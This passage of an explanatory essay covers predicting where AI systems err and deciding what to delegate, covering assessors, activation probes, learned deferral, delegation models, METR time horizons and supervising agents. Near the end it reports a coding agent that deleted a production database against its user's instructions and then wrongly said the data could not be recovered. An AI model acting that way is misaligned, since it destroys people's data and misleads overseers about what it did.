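The ratings help explain why a model can do well on one mathematics test and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, which means it succeeds half the time on questions with a demand of 4.5. A typical question from GSM8K, a grade-school test, has a demand of 2, and the model got 90.5% of the test right. It got 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

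### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers then trained three types of assessor for 15 language models, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1. The first used only the 18 ratings and the guessing score, the second used a numerical summary of each question's wording, and the third was a small language model trained further on the full text. The table gives each type's average AUROC, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

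| What the assessor used | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the wording | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

All three assessors did well on questions similar to their training questions. On new benchmarks, the assessor based on wording did no better than chance, probably because it had learned features that predicted failure only in its training benchmarks. Testing it only on familiar questions would not have revealed this problem.

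An earlier preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), reports results for individual models. When the demand-based assessor moved from familiar questions to new benchmarks, its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Other reasoning models showed drops similar to o1's. The researchers suggest that the battery has too few questions hard enough that such models fail them. If so, harder questions might improve the predictions, but the GPT-4o result may not carry over to current reasoning models.

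These results are relevant to the first premise, that people cannot recognise a set of tasks free of unnoticed error. Errors that look scattered when tasks are ranked only by how hard people find them may cluster when the tasks are described with better features.

A rough calculation for o1, which got 15.7% of the questions wrong, shows how far this could help. It assumes that the assessor's risk scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

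| | Familiar kinds of question (AUROC 0.85) | New benchmarks (AUROC 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the safest half | 3% | 8% |
| Error rate in the safest tenth | 0.6% | 4% |
| Share of all errors in the riskiest fifth | 62% | 42% |

On these assumptions, a user who tolerates a 1% error rate could delegate about a tenth of familiar questions. She would first have to test about 300 fresh questions from that tenth and find no errors, because the figures for the safest tenth depend heavily on the shape of the curves. Even the questions the assessor rated safest would not be free of error. The assessor would be more useful for choosing what to check than what to delegate, since even on new benchmarks the riskiest fifth of questions would contain two-fifths of the errors.

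### Reading a model's activations

An assessor treats the AI system as a black box. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked inside several open models in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They had each model answer thousands of mathematics and programming problems several times. For most of the mathematics tests, they recorded whether the most common of five answers was right. They also recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer.

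The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of success. The researchers fitted the weights to one set of problems, used a second set to choose which layer of the model to read, and tested the probe on a third.

On 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.85 for both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. A predictor that used only the words in each problem scored between 0.76 and 0.78. On programming problems, the probes scored about 0.9 for two weak models but about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B.

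The probes were less reliable on tests they were not trained on, even within mathematics. A probe trained on MATH for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.74 on that test and 0.52 on GSM8K, which is close to chance. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, switching from MATH to GSM8K lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.69. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works for programming. Probes also require access to a model's activations, so people who use a closed commercial model would have to rely on its provider to run them.

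### What routing by probes saves

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose which of five options should answer each problem: two small models, or GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium or high reasoning effort. For each problem, their router picks the option with the highest value of

predicted probability of success − *λ* × cost,

where cost is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a larger *λ* puts more weight on saving money.

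Always using high effort on MATH gave 92.0% accuracy and cost $40.00. The router gave 92.1% and cost 69% less, at $12.56, including the cost of reading every model's activations. But most of that saving was available without a probe, since always using medium effort gave 91.4% for $11.78. With a larger *λ*, the router gave 91.7% for $10.35, before the small cost of reading activations. The probes therefore saved about 12% compared with always using medium effort, the best simple alternative.

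On GSM8K, the router had no advantage over always using one small model, which got 94.5% right at low cost. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, it matched the accuracy of high effort at a cost the paper reports as 37% lower, although its dollar figures imply 34%.

A router with perfect predictions of which option would succeed could have reached 95.7% on MATH for about $6.40. Better predictions would therefore help much more than the present probes do.

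### Longer reasoning and human difficulty

The paper reports that probes get worse as a model reasons for longer. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Most of that fall comes from the 30 AIME problems, only two of which the model failed at high effort. Without AIME, the average fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. The paper reports that a more flexible probe recovers much of the loss, but this result depends on the same two failures. On the other two tests, the flexible probe did worse than the simple one.

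Better evidence comes from 2,975 questions from the AMC, a competition for secondary-school students. The probe's AUROC on these fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.74 at medium and 0.69 at high, where the model still failed nearly 500 questions. It did not fall on MATH. One possible reason for the decline on the AMC is that a model that reasons at length has more chances to go wrong, or to recover, after the probe has made its prediction.

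The AMC questions also come with difficulty scores estimated from students' results, so the researchers could compare what is hard for people with what is hard for the model. Probes predicted the students' difficulty scores from the activations much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose, the correlation between the difficulty predicted for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. Some of this fall may be due to the probe's less accurate predictions at high effort.

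At every level of effort, the probe nevertheless predicted the model's failures better than difficulty scores based on thousands of students did. This supports the view that errors can be more predictable than they look to users, who would usually have only their own guess at the difficulty.

GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning on questions that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A user who treats long reasoning as a sign of trouble would therefore check many correct answers.

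### When deferral makes things worse

Correctly predicting that the AI will fail does not by itself justify passing the task to a person, who may be even more likely to fail. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor, who is worse at them.

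Suppose there are 800 pigmented and 200 unpigmented growths. The model gets 90% of the pigmented growths and 70% of the unpigmented ones right, while the doctor gets 95% and 60% right.

| Who decides | Errors, pigmented | Errors, unpigmented | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Doctor decides everything | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Doctor takes the 200 unpigmented cases | 80 | 80 | 160 |
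| Doctor takes 200 pigmented cases | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Doctor takes all 800 pigmented cases | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If the model defers the cases it is least sure of to the doctor, the two together make more errors than either would alone. They make the fewest errors when the doctor gets the cases on which the model is more confident, because she is even better than the model at those.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the fewest errors result from deferring whenever

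P(person is right | task) ≥ P(AI is right | task).

If asking the person costs *c*, as a fraction of the cost of an error, the rule is to defer to her only when her chance of being right exceeds the AI's by at least *c*. The doctor is 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI on pigmented growths, so asking her is worthwhile only if an error costs at least 20 times as much as her time on one case. Chow's rule, which sets a fixed cost for abstaining, is the special case in which the person is equally accurate on every task.

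### Learning when to defer

Applying the comparison requires estimating the person's chance of success as well as the AI's. Mozannar and Sontag learn both together by adding a "defer" option to a classifier, a model that chooses among fixed labels. The training data contain the right label for each case and the person's own decision. Training rewards the classifier for choosing the right label in every case, and also for deferring in cases where the person was right.

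With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, this correctly compares the best label's chance of being right with the person's. Suppose the best label for a case has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 60% chance. The trained classifier gives that label a score of 0.7/1.6, or about 0.44, and "defer" a score of 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, so it labels the case itself.

Training the parts together also lets a simple classifier specialise. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier can separate cases only with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups of cases. If an expert handles the larger group well, the classifier can leave that group to the expert and fit its line to the other. A classifier trained separately would fit one line to both groups and do badly on both.

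Madras and colleagues tested learned deferral on data about reoffending and patients' health. In one test, the simulated decision-maker had information the model lacked but was unreliable on one subgroup and less accurate than the model overall. The learned rule sent the decision-maker more cases from the group it handled well, and the best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone. A rule that ignored the decision-maker's weaknesses did worse at every rate of deferral. These results come from small classifiers and simulated people with a fixed weakness, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how much it would improve decisions in a real office.

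Most users of a language model cannot retrain it, and a report or a program is not a choice among fixed labels. Users can still estimate separately how likely the AI and the person are to be right, for example with an assessor for the AI and records of the person's past work. They can then compare the two estimates, but they lose the benefit of specialisation. The records can be hard to obtain, because someone has to know which of the person's decisions were right. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers, but a pooled estimate would miss an individual doctor's weakness. Her performance may also change when she is tired or overloaded. Several more recent works, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), study deferral to more than one expert.

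### Checking the predictor

An error predictor can stop working without any visible sign. Suppose a predictor flags 200 of 1,000 outputs for review, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. The developer then updates the AI system, which now makes 60 errors, only 20 of them in the flagged outputs. A team that reviews only the flagged outputs sees errors fall from 40 to 20 and concludes that the system has improved.

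Checking a random sample of the 800 outputs the assessor does not flag would help reveal the problem. In 100 of these outputs, a careful reviewer would find about one error on average before the update and five after it. If she raised an alarm whenever she found at least four errors, she would detect the change about three-quarters of the time. If nothing had changed, she would raise an alarm in fewer than 5% of batches.

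Measuring the predictor's performance precisely takes many more checks. At a 2% error rate, 500 random checks yield only about 10 errors, and with so few, a measured AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to nearly 1.

A deferral rule needs to be checked on random samples of both the doctor's cases and the model's. Once the rule sends all pigmented cases to the doctor, nobody learns whether a newer model is now better than she is at judging them, and the clinic stops collecting evidence of her accuracy on unpigmented ones. The clinic would have to run the model on some of her cases, where its answer need not affect the patient, and ask her to judge some of the model's cases.

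These costs are easiest to justify when many people use the same system for similar work, because they can all share one predictor and one set of checks. A predictor is also much quicker to update than a person's expectations. Before releasing a new model, a developer with a bank of rated questions can run the model on them and train a new demand-based assessor. The training took Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues about four seconds per model on a laptop processor.

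## Deciding what to delegate when reliability varies by task

Most people who use AI systems must decide which tasks to hand over without a tested way to predict errors. Here, *delegating* a task means handing it over and deciding how thoroughly to check the result. Sending an AI translation straight to a client and sending it after a line-by-line check are different delegations, and one can be sensible when the other is not.

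### The expected-value rule

Measure every outcome against doing the task by hand. Let *G* be the gain from a right output, *L* the loss from a wrong one that somebody uses, and *p* the chance that the output is right. Delegating without a check is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose instead that a person checks the output at a cost of *c*, notices an error with probability *d*, and does the task by hand whenever she finds one. An error she catches then leaves her where she would have been without AI, apart from the cost of the check, so delegating is worth

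*pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

We have to use these formulas with the success rate for the kind of task being delegated. Suppose a system gets 95% of 1,000 tasks right and each correct output saves $10, but the tasks are of two types.

| | Right | Wrong | Total value if an error costs $90 | Total value if an error costs $290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 tasks at 99% | 891 | 9 | $8,100 | $6,300 |
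| 100 tasks at 60% | 60 | 40 | −$3,000 | −$11,000 |
| All 1,000 tasks | 951 | 49 | $5,100 | −$4,700 |

If an error costs $90, delegating without checking is profitable when the success rate is above 90%. A user who knows only the AI's average success rate delegates everything and gives up $3,000. If an error costs $290, the threshold rises to about 97%, so the same average leads her to delegate nothing and give up the $6,300 she could have gained on the first type.

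Cheap checks remove most of this cost. With a $90 loss, a $1 check and a 90% detection rate, she can check all 1,000 outputs and gain about $8,070. Someone who knew the two types would check only the second and gain $8,240. Knowing the types is therefore worth about $170, down from $3,000 without checks.

### A model of uneven reliability

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses economic theory to study a user who knows only the average. Tasks lie along a line, and the right answer varies along it as a Brownian motion, a random path that can change noticeably over a short distance. The AI knows the right answer at points scattered at random and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error at a point *x* between known points *a* and *b* is

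(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*).

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so the AI does badly in long gaps.

Users also land in long gaps more often than in short ones. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span at a randomly chosen point averages 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the average user encounters twice the error that a benchmark with one question per gap would show.

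In the model, scaling means adding known points. If their density doubles, the average error halves, but the gaps are now 1 and 4 metres and the user still spends 80% of her time in the long ones. Her average error still exceeds the benchmark's by the same factor. A developer could lower that factor by filling the longest gaps first, since halving an 8-metre gap reduces users' average error 16 times as much as halving a 2-metre one. On a benchmark with one question per gap, both improvements would raise the score equally.

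How far this applies to real benchmarks depends on how their makers choose questions. A benchmark drawn from users' own tasks would have no such shortfall, and one built from unusually hard problems would make a system look worse than most users find it. Gans offers no measurements of either. He also assumes that scaling never worsens performance on any task, but real updates can introduce new errors.

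In the model, knowing how reliable the AI is on each task is most valuable when a user without that knowledge would just break even by delegating everything. At that point, a user who could see the expected error on each task and declined the bad ones would gain, on average, about a third of what a perfect answer is worth. If the AI were much worse, a user without this information would not use it at all, and if it were much better, few tasks would be worth avoiding.

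Organisations and their workers can both delegate too much in this model. An organisation that relies on the benchmark adopts the AI too early, because its workers encounter more error than the benchmark showed. A worker then delegates too much if she saves herself effort and the organisation pays for the errors. If she values the effort of doing a task by hand at $25, she will delegate it even when the organisation expects to lose up to $25 on the output. Some of this delegation may be less wasteful than it looks, because the organisation's expected loss leaves out the effort she saves, and she might use the saved time for other work.

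### Manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation

Workers in Gans's model of over-delegation do not choose how carefully to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add that choice. If the AI is right with probability *p*ₐ and the worker with probability *p*_w, a delegated task ends in success with probability

*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ*(*s*) × *p*_w,

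where *φ*(*s*) is the detection rate she achieves with checking effort *s*. The second term covers AI errors that she notices and then puts right by redoing the task. Detection rises with effort, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. One formula the paper uses is *φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *α* measures how good she is at checking.

The worker picks whatever is best for her, given her effort and what success is worth to her personally. In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. Read in dollars, a success instead of a failure is worth $14 to her and $26 to her employer. Delegating without a check lowers her chance of success by 10 percentage points, which costs her $1.40 on average, so she does it only if the manual work would cost her more than $1.40 in effort. With these numbers, three similar workers make three different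 choices:

| | Effort of manual work | Errors caught with $1 of checking | Best choice for the worker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | $1.35 | 17% | Manual work | 75% |
| Second worker | $1.45 | 17% | Unchecked delegation | 65% |
| Third worker | $1.45 | 67% | Delegation with $0.76 of checking | 81% |

The first two workers differ by ten cents of effort, but their success rates differ by 10 points. Checking takes the second worker more effort than it is worth to her, and her employer bears most of the loss from errors. She is not careless or deceived about the AI. The third worker does better than she or the AI would alone because she is good at checking.

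A more reliable AI can make results worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation costs the first worker only $0.70, so she stops doing the work herself and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for observable checking reduces such losses in their example, though not for every worker.

The switches are sudden partly because Huang and colleagues assume that each extra task delegated brings the same benefit. When they add a cost that grows faster as a worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is more gradual. The main version also assumes that the worker knows the AI's success rate. A worker who overestimates it delegates too much over a wider range of abilities.

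The paper illustrates the model with one clinician's diagnoses from chest X-rays. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, so the rates represent 17, 15 and 14 correct diagnoses, and the 9% estimate depends on the one-case difference between 15 and 14. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data and do not claim that it confirms the theory.

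### Longer tasks and stricter standards

The length of a task is one thing a user can often judge in advance, and it affects the success rate a great deal. METR measures task length by how long skilled people need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. METR estimates both by fitting a curve that can be written as

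success rate = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls with length. In 2025 METR published the first two figures in each row below. The last column extends the same curves to a 95% success rate.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95%, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | about 4 minutes |
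| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | about 2 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but their 80% horizons were almost equal. A user who needs four successes in five would therefore have gained very little by switching from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated success rate on an hour-long task is only about 71%, even though that task is well within its 50% horizon. The 95% figures are rough because small errors in the slope of the fitted curve have a large effect so far from the 50% point.

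METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised the two 50% horizons to 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR put the 50% horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A horizon is also an average over different kinds of task, mostly in software, so it can hide the same differences as the 95% in the first example. Splitting a long job into short ones does not by itself make it safe. If a user cuts a four-and-a-half-hour job into ten 27-minute pieces, each with an 80% chance of success, and failures are independent, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time. If she checks each piece before the next one starts, she will have to repair two on average.

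### Taking control back during a long run

Failures during a long agent run may not be independent. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file and then draw another wrong conclusion from the result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies a supervisor who can switch between letting an agent work alone and directing the work herself with AI assistance. Directing the work takes more resources but produces fewer errors, and each switch also takes resources.

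They model errors as a *Hawkes process*, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time *t* is

*μ* + Σ *a* × e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where *μ* is the rate without any recent incidents, *t*ᵢ are the times of past ones, *a* is the jump after each incident and *b* is how fast it fades. Suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours, and each error adds two per hour, an effect that halves every ten minutes. Right after an error, the risk is five times its normal level. An hour later it is only about 6% above normal, so the supervisor could reasonably hand control back.

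Yan and colleagues used two datasets to test whether earlier incidents help to forecast later ones. AgentLogs contains records of coding agents at work on GitHub. The researchers labelled errors in 163 sessions and tested their forecasts on 78 sessions, with 52 incidents, that they had not used to fit the model. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs of agents on multi-step tasks, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. On both datasets, the model predicted better with past incidents than without them.

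The improvement on these data is real but small. For the timing of errors in AgentLogs, it was 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval, 3.0 to 17.6). If that is the total over the 52 incidents, each incident is about 1.2 times as likely under the model, on average. The same calculation for ODCV-Bench gives a factor of about 1.15 per failure. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, they had tried other versions of the model before settling on the larger test set, and the intervals do not account for either problem.

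Even if early errors predict later ones, this does not show that one error causes the next. Some sessions may be harder than others, and a hard session will have more errors both early and late. The supervisor should treat an early error as a warning either way, but her best response depends on the cause. If a false belief in the agent's working notes is causing the errors, she can correct it or restart the run. If the task is too hard for the agent, a restart will probably fail too, and she should do the work herself.

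The researchers also trained a program to decide when to switch between the human and the AI, and it did better than leaving either in charge throughout. They tested it in a simulation that they had built so that errors cluster and checking reduces their spread. They also assumed that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, because the approach requires her to notice the first error, though not to foresee it.

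### Criteria that do not require foresight

For some tasks, a user can put an upper limit on the average loss from errors without knowing which outputs will be wrong. If a share *e* of outputs are wrong and no error can cost more than *M*, the average loss per task is at most *e* × *M*. With a 5% error rate and a maximum loss of $40, that is $2 a task. If each right output saves $10, delegation pays even if every error causes the maximum loss.

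Knowing the average loss does not give the same protection. Suppose an error would cost $10,000 in four of 1,000 tasks and nothing in the rest, which is also $40 on average. If the 50 errors fall at random, the expected loss is $2,000. If they include all four of those tasks, the loss is $40,000. So a user who cannot predict errors should look at the worst loss a task allows. She can often lower it, for example by giving an agent that books travel a prepaid card with $500 on it.

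Permissions can set such a limit more dependably than instructions, because an agent that can reach only a copy of a database cannot delete the original, whatever mistake it makes. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its user had repeatedly told it not to make such changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Yan and colleagues regard restricted permissions and separate working environments as the first defence, with supervision for the risks that remain.

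*Reversibility* also limits loss. A user can easily discard a bad draft or restore an earlier version of a file, but she cannot recall a letter that a customer has read. An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet takes seconds to correct, but the company may already have used it to set prices.

When an error could be both severe and permanent, a good average is not enough to justify delegating the task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a high average. They point out that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming even a limit of one failure in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 error-free trials, so for most users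 it is more practical to remove the agent's power to cause such harm.

*Cheap verification* also limits losses, as the $1 check did in the first example, but only if it catches most of the errors.

The last criterion is whether the user can *tolerate a known error rate*. A company that sorts 10,000 customer comments by topic can accept 5% in the wrong category if it only wants to know the most common complaint. It has to measure the rate on its own comments, and even an acceptable rate can be a problem if the errors are concentrated in one group. If the system missorts all 500 comments written in Polish and no others, the error rate is 5%, but the company doesn't learn what those customers complain about.

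### Delegating to colleagues

Managers already delegate to people whose errors they cannot foresee. A partner in an accounting firm does not know which entry a junior will get wrong next week, but she still delegates the work and doesn't check every entry. On this view, requiring managers to know where an AI system will err before they delegate to it holds the system to a standard that no employee meets.

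The comparison works well for track records. The partner trusts the junior because of past results, and she can collect results for an AI system much faster, since it can do thousands of graded tasks in a day. But a few results are a better guide to how a colleague will do on other tasks than to how a system with unfamiliar strengths will. An update can also make the system's record out of date overnight, while a junior rarely changes that quickly.

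*Liability* carries over in part from human professionals to AI systems. It compensates people harmed by an error and gives professionals a reason to be careful. When an AI system errs, a contract or an insurance policy can provide the compensation if a solvent party has agreed to pay. But an AI system has no licence or income to lose, so the incentive to be careful has to act on its developer or the firm that uses it. As in the model of Huang and colleagues, that incentive fails if the person who decides how much to check bears little of the loss.

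The comparison is weakest when many people use the same system. Suppose 100 firms each employ a clerk with a 5% chance of misreading a new tax rule, independently of the others. On average, five firms will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in ten million. If all 100 instead use one AI model with a 5% chance of misreading the rule for all of them, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 get it wrong. Accountants and tax offices that could easily correct five mistaken returns might be unable to handle 100.

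Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two colleagues each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. If two copies of one model miss the same 10%, the second copy catches nothing the first missed. A different model may help less than people expect, since LeGris and colleagues found that models' results on visual puzzles were more like one another's than like people's. Human errors are not fully independent either, because clerks who took the same course may have learned the same mistake.

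One advantage of repetition is that a shared error is easier to find and to fix everywhere. If a model makes the same mistake in 5% of a company's letters, a careful reviewer who reads 60 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company benefits from this only if it holds back the rest of the batch until she has finished.
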